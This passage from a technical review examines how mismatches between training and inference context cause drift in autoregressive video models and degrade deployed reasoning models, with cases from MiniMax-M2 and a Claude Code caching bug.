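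### Losses that stop at the cache

Self Forcing matches the training context to the inference context, but gradients from the loss on a later chunk do not flow back into the cached history. In Shang and colleagues' segmented language model, by contrast, the gradient passed through at least one cache update.

*Self Gradient Forcing* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this leaves the writing pass without supervision. If chunk 5 comes out badly because the entry for chunk 2 lacks useful information, the loss can change how chunk 5 uses that entry but not how the model writes it. Because the writing pass shares its parameters with the denoising passes, every update changes it, but no loss corrects the result.

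Training ran out of memory when the whole cache was kept differentiable. Self Gradient Forcing instead uses two passes. The first generates the video without gradients and records the finished chunks and the noisy inputs of the selected step. The second processes all of these in parallel under a causal mask, recomputing the cache entries with gradients on while the chunks stay fixed. Peak memory rose from 79 to 87 GB and training time by 13%. The second pass reproduced the first to within 1.4%, a difference Zhuang and colleagues attribute to rounding.

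*Connected Self Forcing* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2026) extends the gradient one stage further. The gradient from the loss on chunk 5 flows back through the cache entry for chunk 2 and the pass that wrote it, then through the denoising pass that generated chunk 2. It does not continue into the generation of chunk 1. The software recomputes each stage when needed to save memory.

Both groups trained on 5-second windows and tested much longer videos with VBench-Long, the benchmark's version for long videos. The table gives the mean of six of its scores on a scale of 0 to 100: aesthetic quality, background consistency, image quality, motion smoothness, subject consistency and flickering. The models started from teacher forcing or consistency distillation, which trains a model to denoise in few steps.

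| Training runs by | Starting point | Video length | Self Forcing | Self Gradient Forcing | Connected Self Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues | Teacher forcing | 5 s | 86.6 | 88.2 | – |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Teacher forcing | 60 s | 85.4 | 88.3 | – |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Teacher forcing | 240 s | 83.9 | 87.4 | – |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Consistency distillation | 5 s | 86.8 | 87.2 | – |
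| Zhuang and colleagues | Consistency distillation | 60 s | 86.0 | 86.2 | – |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Consistency distillation | 240 s | 83.9 | 84.2 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | Teacher forcing | 60 s | 86.5 | 85.8 | 87.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Teacher forcing | 240 s | 85.5 | 85.0 | 87.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Consistency distillation | 60 s | 85.4 | 85.6 | 85.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Consistency distillation | 240 s | 84.2 | 84.1 | 85.2 |

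The two groups got different results with Self Gradient Forcing. With a teacher-forced start, it scored about three points higher than Self Forcing in Zhuang and colleagues' runs, but about half a point lower when Zhang and colleagues trained both methods themselves. Differences in training may therefore matter as much as the missing gradient. The lead in Zhuang and colleagues' runs was already 1.6 points at 5 seconds, so a good part of it does not come from exceeding the trained length.

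Human raters saw a clearer difference than the automatic averages suggest. In more than 1,900 paired judgements of 60- and 240-second videos, they preferred Self Gradient Forcing to Self Forcing by a margin of 30 to 49 percentage points. The margin was 33 to 34 points for chunk-wise models that started from consistency distillation, even though their automatic averages were nearly equal.

Zhang and colleagues varied the gradient directly in an experiment with 60-second videos, starting from consistency distillation. They separately reported dynamic degree, which measures how much motion a video contains.

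| Gradient from later chunks to earlier ones | Mean of six scores | Dynamic degree |
|---|---|---|
| None (Self Forcing) | 85.4 | 44 |
| Connected Self Forcing, half strength | 84.3 | 85 |
| Connected Self Forcing, full strength | 85.9 | 60 |
| Full backpropagation through the history | 85.3 | 57 |

Full backpropagation produced more motion than Self Forcing, which lacks the gradient, but scored no better on quality. This suggests that the missing gradient is not the main cause of drift. The half-strength version scored worse than both no feedback and full feedback, which is hard to explain except as a tradeoff between quality and motion or as variation between training runs. In a one-dimensional toy problem, however, Connected Self Forcing kept improving towards the performance of full backpropagation after Self Forcing had levelled off.

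### Cache entries written in unfamiliar windows

Shin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Distribution Forcing for Long Video Generation at Test Time*, trace drift to the context the model uses when it writes each cache entry. In training, the entry for chunk 1 depends on chunk 1 alone, and the context for every later entry runs unbroken from chunk 1. In a long video with a three-chunk rolling cache, the model writes the entry for chunk 9 with only chunks 6, 7 and 8 as context, which never happens in training. The mask that Huang and colleagues added does not fix this, because it changes only how the last chunk reads the cache.

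In one example, Shin and colleagues generated chunk 7 three times from the same six earlier chunks, changing only how the model wrote the cache entry for chunk 6. Chunk 7 looked normal when the model wrote that entry with no other chunk visible, but degraded when it used a rolling window, whether or not the window included the opening chunk. The context frames were identical, so the damage must have come from the cached states.

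Their remedy, In-Distribution Forcing, needs no retraining. To generate chunk 10 with a Self Forcing model, the software fills the cache like this:

- The opening chunk keeps its original entry and its original position.
- The model writes the entry for chunk 8 with no other chunk visible, as it did for chunk 1 in training.
- It writes the entry for chunk 9 on top of chunk 8 only, as it did for chunk 2 on top of chunk 1.
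- The software renumbers chunks 8 and 9 so that they directly follow the opening chunk.

Nothing changes within the first 5 seconds, so quality at the trained length stays the same. Shin and colleagues added the parts one at a time and tested 120-second videos. Colour stability compares the colours of the first and last frames, and motion stability compares the amount of motion in the first and last 5 seconds. The best score for both is 100.

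| Cache | Aesthetic quality | Dynamic degree | Colour stability | Motion stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling window | 50.0 | 30.0 | 25.5 | 46.9 |
| Opening chunk kept | 55.2 | 46.9 | 48.7 | 67.2 |
| Opening chunk kept, positions renumbered | 54.1 | 65.4 | 60.7 | 87.5 |
| Full In-Distribution Forcing | 58.2 | 65.7 | 72.4 | 89.1 |

Keeping the opening chunk accounts for about half of the gain in colour stability, and renumbering and the new way of writing cache entries each contribute about a quarter.

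Shin and colleagues describe the resulting window as exactly in-distribution, which seems too strong. The only chunk the model wrote alone in training was the opening one, which has a single-image latent frame that chunks from the middle of a video lack. The opening chunk was also never followed directly, during training, by an entry the model had written alone.

They applied the method from the first chunk to LongLive, a model trained on minute-long videos, and it raised colour stability at 30 seconds from 59.7 to 73.1. Because 30 seconds is well within the trained length, an unfamiliar window beyond that length cannot explain the gain. Writing each entry on its own also stops errors in old entries from passing into new ones, which may be a large part of the benefit.

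### Keeping the opening frames

Rolling Forcing and Deep Forcing both keep opening frames in the cache and renumber them so that their positions stay close to the current frame's. Only Rolling Forcing retrains the model.

*Rolling Forcing* (Liu, Hu et al., 2025) caches the keys of the opening frames before rotation and recomputes their rotation as the video advances. The model denoises five frames together instead of finishing one before starting the next. Each frame is noisier than the one before, and attention runs in both directions. Each pass completes one frame and adds a new one made of pure noise. Later frames can therefore influence an earlier one before it is final, which is meant to stop errors from spreading. Training takes 3,000 steps on the model's own 5-second rollouts, and the model can then generate for several minutes at 16 frames per second. NVIDIA groups Rolling Forcing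 with LongLive and Self-Forcing++, which train on longer rollouts and compute the loss on a short window at a time, but Liu and colleagues say they trained only on 5-second clips.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Forcing*, argue that this training creates a new mismatch. The loss is computed on the model's estimates for all five frames in a window, including one made directly from pure noise, so it covers a mixture of rough and refined frames. At inference, every finished frame has gone through all five passes. Their method simulates the inference schedule during training and gives the model noisier versions of nearby frames than of distant ones so that it copies less local detail.

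Yi and colleagues found that the last chunk in the Self Forcing model attends strongly to frames in the middle of the clip as well as to the first few. Their method, Deep Forcing, leaves the model's weights unchanged but keeps opening frames fixed in 40% to 60% of the attention window. The rest holds the most recent frames and the older tokens that these attend to most. In 50-second videos, a larger fixed share reduced the change in aesthetic quality between start and end. Without renumbering of frame positions, the video flickered and sometimes returned to its opening frames.

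Shin and colleagues ran the Self Forcing model with three different caches at four lengths. These are the scores for colour stability and, in brackets, dynamic degree:

| Cache | 30 s | 60 s | 120 s | 240 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling window | 37.5 (44.6) | 30.6 (36.8) | 25.5 (30.0) | 21.0 (29.6) |
| Deep Forcing | 63.6 (59.2) | 65.1 (50.5) | 59.7 (45.5) | 62.5 (58.8) |
| In-Distribution Forcing | 72.1 (65.9) | 71.9 (65.8) | 72.4 (65.7) | 70.3 (64.8) |

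The weights are the same throughout, so the cache caused most of the decline with the rolling window. Dual chunk attention similarly helped Llama 2 by keeping token distances within the range seen in training. In a study, 20 participants preferred In-Distribution Forcing to the rolling window every time and to Deep Forcing 95% of the time.

Retraining gives less direct evidence about the cause, because Rolling Forcing changes the cache, the generation order and the weights together. Yi and colleagues report better aesthetic quality than Rolling Forcing with a method that needs no training, which suggests that much of the benefit of methods like Rolling Forcing could come from keeping the opening frames.

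The reason the opening frames matter is less clear. They may act as an attention sink, or they may matter because they differ from all later frames. Zhuang and colleagues measured this difference by encoding the same group of frames as the start of a new video and as part of a longer one. The results differed by 61%. With one extra frame at the start and four preceding groups, the difference fell to 6%. They therefore keep four opening latent frames instead of one when generating one latent frame at a time, which raised aesthetic quality at 60 seconds from 62.7 to 65.3.

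### What the automatic scores can measure

Most of these comparisons rely on automatic scores, and some of those scores can improve when the video gets worse. The rolling window had the highest motion smoothness in the 120-second ablation, 98.3 against 97.8 for In-Distribution Forcing, which Shin and colleagues attribute to its frames having become nearly identical. Dynamic degree detects frozen video, but Zhuang and colleagues found that sudden scene changes and deforming objects raise it, so Self Forcing sometimes scored higher than their method while looking worse.

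Comparisons between the start and end of a video have blind spots too. The colour score is

$$100\Big(1-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert h_{\text{start}}-h_{\text{end}}\rVert_1\Big)$$

where $h_{\text{start}}$ and $h_{\text{end}}$ are histograms of the hues in the first and last frames. A camera that moves from a beach into a forest lowers this score without any fault in the video. Motion stability would be perfect for a video that never moves at all. With the rolling window, it rose from 46.9 at 120 seconds to 56.3 at 240 seconds, although the videos contained no more motion.

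Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same method. At 240 seconds, Self Forcing had a dynamic degree of 30 in Shin and colleagues' test, while the released Self Forcing model scored 62 in Zhuang and colleagues' test. Much of the gap probably comes from the cache, because Zhuang and colleagues kept the opening chunk in it for their baselines as well as for their own method.

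An accurate score of the finished video would not identify the cause of drift, because wrong frames in the context, unfamiliar cached states and a weak writing pass can all produce the same shift in colour. An experiment has to vary one of these and hold the others fixed, as Shin and colleagues did when they kept the frames the same and changed only how the model cached one of them. Replacing the model's own frames with real ones, like the test He and colleagues ran on text, would isolate the effect of wrong frames. Some drift may have another source, since *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) notes that colour shifts and blurring can appear even after training has removed the mismatch in context.

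## Reports from deployed systems

The experiments so far changed a model's context on purpose, but in deployed products it can also change by accident, because it depends on chat applications, coding tools and servers that other people write. Developers often learn of the problem from users' complaints. The best-documented cases involve reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before each answer. The surrounding software determines whether that reasoning stays in the context for later turns.

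### Keeping or stripping earlier reasoning

An arithmetic conversation from jybsuper, in *Efficient Forward Pass for Agent RL*, illustrates the choice. A user asks for 15 + 27 (Q1). The model works out the sum (R1) and answers that it is 42 (A1). The user then asks for that number times 3 (Q2), and the model reasons again (R2) and answers 126 (A2). The context from which it writes R2 depends on what happened to R1:

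| Training | Use | Context for R2 in training | Context for R2 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps reasoning | Keeps reasoning | Q1, R1, A1, Q2 | Q1, R1, A1, Q2 |
| Strips reasoning | Strips reasoning | Q1, A1, Q2 | Q1, A1, Q2 |
| Keeps reasoning | Strips reasoning | Q1, R1, A1, Q2 | Q1, A1, Q2 |
| Strips reasoning | Keeps reasoning | Q1, A1, Q2 | Q1, R1, A1, Q2 |

A model can easily be trained with R1 and run without it by accident. Training software usually puts a whole conversation into one sequence and computes the loss on all the model's turns in a single pass. That is correct as long as no token is changed or removed after the model writes it. If the chat format later removes R1, the model has learned to write R2 from a context that never occurs in use. Removing R1 also moves A1 and Q2 closer to Q1, so both the visible tokens and their positions differ from training.

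Little information disappears here, because A1 repeats the 42. But if the model's first output had been just a command to edit a file, R1 might have been the only record of why it made the edit.

*Sequence Extension*, part of Thinking Machines' documentation for a model-training service, describes the drawbacks of both rules. Stripping the reasoning from earlier turns keeps the context short, but each turn then needs its own training sequence, and the server can't reuse cached states from the point where the text changed. Suppose each turn has 100 tokens of question and answer and 400 of reasoning. Over 50 turns, training processes 25,000 tokens if it keeps the reasoning and 147,500 if it strips it. But the history before the last turn is 24,500 tokens long with the reasoning and 4,900 without.

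Newer models increasingly keep reasoning from earlier turns. Fireworks, a company that hosts and fine-tunes open models, documents the rule for each one. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 always strips reasoning from before the latest user message, K2.6 supports both rules, and K2.7 Code always keeps it. GLM 5.2 strips it by default and GLM 5.3 keeps it by default. DeepSeek V4 keeps it if the conversation gives the model tools and strips it otherwise. Even the stripping rule usually keeps the reasoning between tool calls since the last user message. AWS's *Extended thinking* says that, for earlier Claude models, the API ignores reasoning from previous turns.

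### Building training data to match

A developer who fine-tunes a model that strips reasoning from earlier turns can split each conversation into several training examples. Fireworks makes one example per user turn, each with the history as the model will receive it in use. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar scheme that makes up to five examples from each conversation and computes the loss only on the last turn, including its reasoning.

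This repeats much of the same text, so jybsuper found two faster ways to get the same result. One trains on a turn with its reasoning, deletes that turn from the key-value cache, and adds it back without the reasoning before continuing. The other includes every answer in the sequence twice, once with reasoning to compute the loss and once without it as context for later turns. Both copies start at the same position index. An attention mask hides the copy with reasoning from everything after it, including the plain copy, which prevents the kind of leak that occurred in the recommender's packed prompts.

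On a three-turn conversation with Qwen3-4B, the most likely token matched the one from separate passes at 110 of 111 positions with the cache method and at 109 with the mask method. jybsuper attributes the differences to rounding in the GPU code. The test checks that the computation is correct, but it does not measure how much training a model the wrong way would degrade its performance.

Thinking Machines doubts that the mismatch matters much for reinforcement learning. Qwen3's original training removed earlier reasoning from the context, but Thinking Machines expects a model to adapt quickly if further training keeps that reasoning. The company gives no measurements to support this.

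### MiniMax-M2 with and without its earlier reasoning

The Chinese company MiniMax released M2, an open model for coding and other tasks with tools, in October 2025. M2 reasons between tool calls and relies on having all its earlier reasoning in context. A few days after the release, MiniMax (2025) published scores for the model with that reasoning kept and discarded:

| Benchmark | Kept | Discarded | Difference |
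|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |
| Tau² (customer service with tools) | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench (agent tasks) | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |

On Tau², discarding the reasoning raised the failure rate from 13% to 36%. On SWE-bench Verified, the difference is small enough that chance could explain it, and MiniMax reports no repeated runs. One possible reason for the smaller effect is that a coding agent's edits and test results stay in the context, so it can recover much of its plan from them.

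The technical report *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a similar test that strips earlier reasoning before every call to the model. It reports that keeping the reasoning helped especially in deep search and software engineering, but gives no figures. The claim about software engineering is hard to reconcile with the 2025 scores, where the coding benchmark had the smallest difference.

MiniMax published the comparison because users were running M2 without its reasoning. MiniMax's *Aligning to What* (2025), a post from the same week by a member of the M2 team, attributes much of the feedback about poor performance to client software that discarded the reasoning, as is common with simpler reasoning models. One reader asked whether this was why M2, in a chat application, sometimes got questions wrong in later rounds that it had answered correctly in the first, but the post has no reply.

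According to MiniMax, the main cause was that OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions interface had no way to send reasoning back to the model. Anthropic's interface did, but many applications that used it with other companies' models left the reasoning out. MiniMax added a separate reasoning field to its own version of the OpenAI interface and worked with software makers such as OpenRouter, Ollama and Cline to send the reasoning back correctly.

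### The caching change in Claude Code

In spring 2026 Anthropic made a similar mistake in Claude Code, its coding agent. Users had complained for weeks of worse results. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traced the complaints to three separate changes, one of which removed the model's earlier reasoning.

Claude Code normally keeps all the reasoning in a session, so that the model has its reasons for past edits in context. The server also caches the processed conversation but evicts it after a period of inactivity, so the next message requires processing the whole conversation again. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team described an extreme case in which a user returns after an hour to a session of 900,000 tokens and one message uses up a significant share of the user's allowance (InfoQ, 2026).

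On March 26 Anthropic shipped a change to reduce this cost. The software was supposed to clear old reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing at every turn for the rest of the session, so the model had only its latest block of reasoning instead of everything it had written since the pause. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning for the current task disappeared.

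Users reported that Claude had become forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. Some also reached their usage limits sooner. Anthropic believes the bug caused this too, because each request now differed from the cached version and the server had to process it again. This added to the processing that the change was meant to reduce.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, automated tests and internal use. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments at Anthropic made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on April 10. Afterwards it had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

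The account gives no measurement of how much the lost reasoning hurt, though Anthropic reports a 3% drop on one evaluation from another change, an instruction to write more briefly. User reports can't isolate the bug's effect because Anthropic had also lowered the default amount of reasoning for the same two models from March 4 to April 7, a period that covered all but the last three days of the bug.

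Anthropic has since made its interface stricter about edited histories for a different reason, to make it harder to train rival models on Claude's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the server checks, starting with Claude Fable 5.1, whether anything before a block of reasoning has changed since the model wrote it. Updating the date in the system prompt or shortening an old tool result is enough to invalidate the block and all later ones. For accounts created since August 31, 2026, the server then returns an error by default. But if a conversation moves from Fable 5.1 to an earlier model, the server drops Fable's reasoning silently unless the developer has asked for a report.

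### An offset added to every new token

Position errors can also arise when a model switches from processing a prompt to generating text. In *A Better Start for Language Models*, Qiao (2026) found one in a research prototype, but the cause lies in the way most servers generate text.

Language models predict worst at the start of a text, where they have little context. Qiao trained a small vector for each subject area and added it to the embeddings of the first one to five tokens, without changing the model. This lowered perplexity on Wikipedia articles by 8% to 28% in eight models.

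Suppose the offset applies only to the first token of a text and the prompt has 100 tokens. The software processes the prompt in one pass and adds the offset to its first token, as in training. With a key-value cache, the 101st token is then processed alone, as an input of length one. Code that adds the offset to the first token of each input therefore adds it again, and does the same for every later token. The correction is to add the offset only to the first token of the whole text.

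Qiao compared the two versions with greedy decoding. The ranges cover several prompts, subject areas and two models:

| Offset | Share of distinct two-token sequences | Repetition of four-token runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75–0.96 | 0.00–0.13 |
| Added to every new token | 0.04–0.66 | 0.05–0.96 |
| Added by position in the whole text | 0.81–0.98 | 0.00–0.09 |

The model still receives all the text in the faulty version, so missing information cannot explain the loss of diversity. The shifted embeddings must have started it, although repetition can then lead to more repetition. A test that only scores existing text would miss the bug, because it processes the whole text in one pass and puts the offset in the right place.

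### Lost information or unfamiliar input

Removing reasoning from the history in M2 or Claude Code takes away information and gives the model a type of input that may not have appeared in its training. The reports from MiniMax and Anthropic do not separate these two effects. To separate them, MiniMax would have to train a version of M2 on stripped histories and then run it on stripped histories, much as Shang and colleagues did for text in segments. Outside researchers retrained one released component, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's draft module, and recovered much of its lost performance.

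Both companies are also describing their own products. MiniMax had an interest in blaming other people's software for the complaints, and its post recommends its own service as the best way to run M2. Anthropic was admitting a fault, which makes its account of the cause more credible, but only Anthropic had access to the data.

In independent experiments, Liu, Qian and colleagues (*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, 2026) gave three Qwen models the same conversation history in two formats. Scores on multi-turn tool use were about 6% to 8% higher with the model's usual message format than with the whole history pasted into a single user message. The information was the same, so the difference comes from the unfamiliar format. Keeping earlier reasoning in the history added another 3% to 5% for the Qwen3 models, even though their original training had removed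 it. The benefit of the extra information seems to have outweighed the harm from the unfamiliar context, but changing only the random seed moved scores by up to about 3%.

Hristov (2026), in *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick*, reworded earlier reasoning instead of deleting it. When another model condensed the reasoning into short notes, six open models then wrote less reasoning in 151 of 172 comparisons, and the number of solved tasks barely changed, from 165 to 166 out of 174. The notes were first checked to make sure they preserved the content. With paraphrases of about the original length, solved tasks fell from 68 to 59 out of 69. The notes differed more from the original than the paraphrases did, so unfamiliar wording alone seems a poor explanation for the drop. The paraphrases may have lost details that mattered.

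The clearest evidence for lost information comes from Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning*. They stopped an agent at a fixed point in a task, removed parts of its earlier reasoning and let it continue:

| Earlier reasoning left in the context | Score |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0.872 |
| Only the latest | 0.872 |
| All except the latest | 0.760 |
| None | 0.675 |

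In another test, the researchers cleared the agent's reasoning after it had written the relevant code to a file, and the score stayed at 0.759. If missing reasoning were harmful in itself, the score should have dropped here too. When the researchers hid an error message that the agent had already received, it ran the command again and got the same error, which resembles the repetition that Claude Code users described.

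Earlier reasoning does not always help, however. When Wang and colleagues deleted all of DeepSeek V4 Flash's earlier reasoning as it worked on 80 longer tasks, its average score rose from 62.7 to 71.8, although the model's own format keeps reasoning when it has tools. Nearly all the gain came from security and web tasks, and the coding score did not change. Deleting a random 5% of the reasoning raised the average by five points, as did deleting 40%, so much of the change may come from runs taking a different course after any edit. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), keeping earlier reasoning lowered Qwen3.8-Flash's average results on three of four conversation tasks, including persuading people to donate, and improved them only in bargaining.

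The bug in Claude Code usually left the latest block of reasoning in place. In Wang and colleagues' fixed-point test, the score was as good with only that block as with the full history, and it fell only when the block was missing. The bug may therefore have done the most damage when a message was sent while a tool was running, because it then removed the current reasoning as well. Anthropic has not published the data needed to check this.
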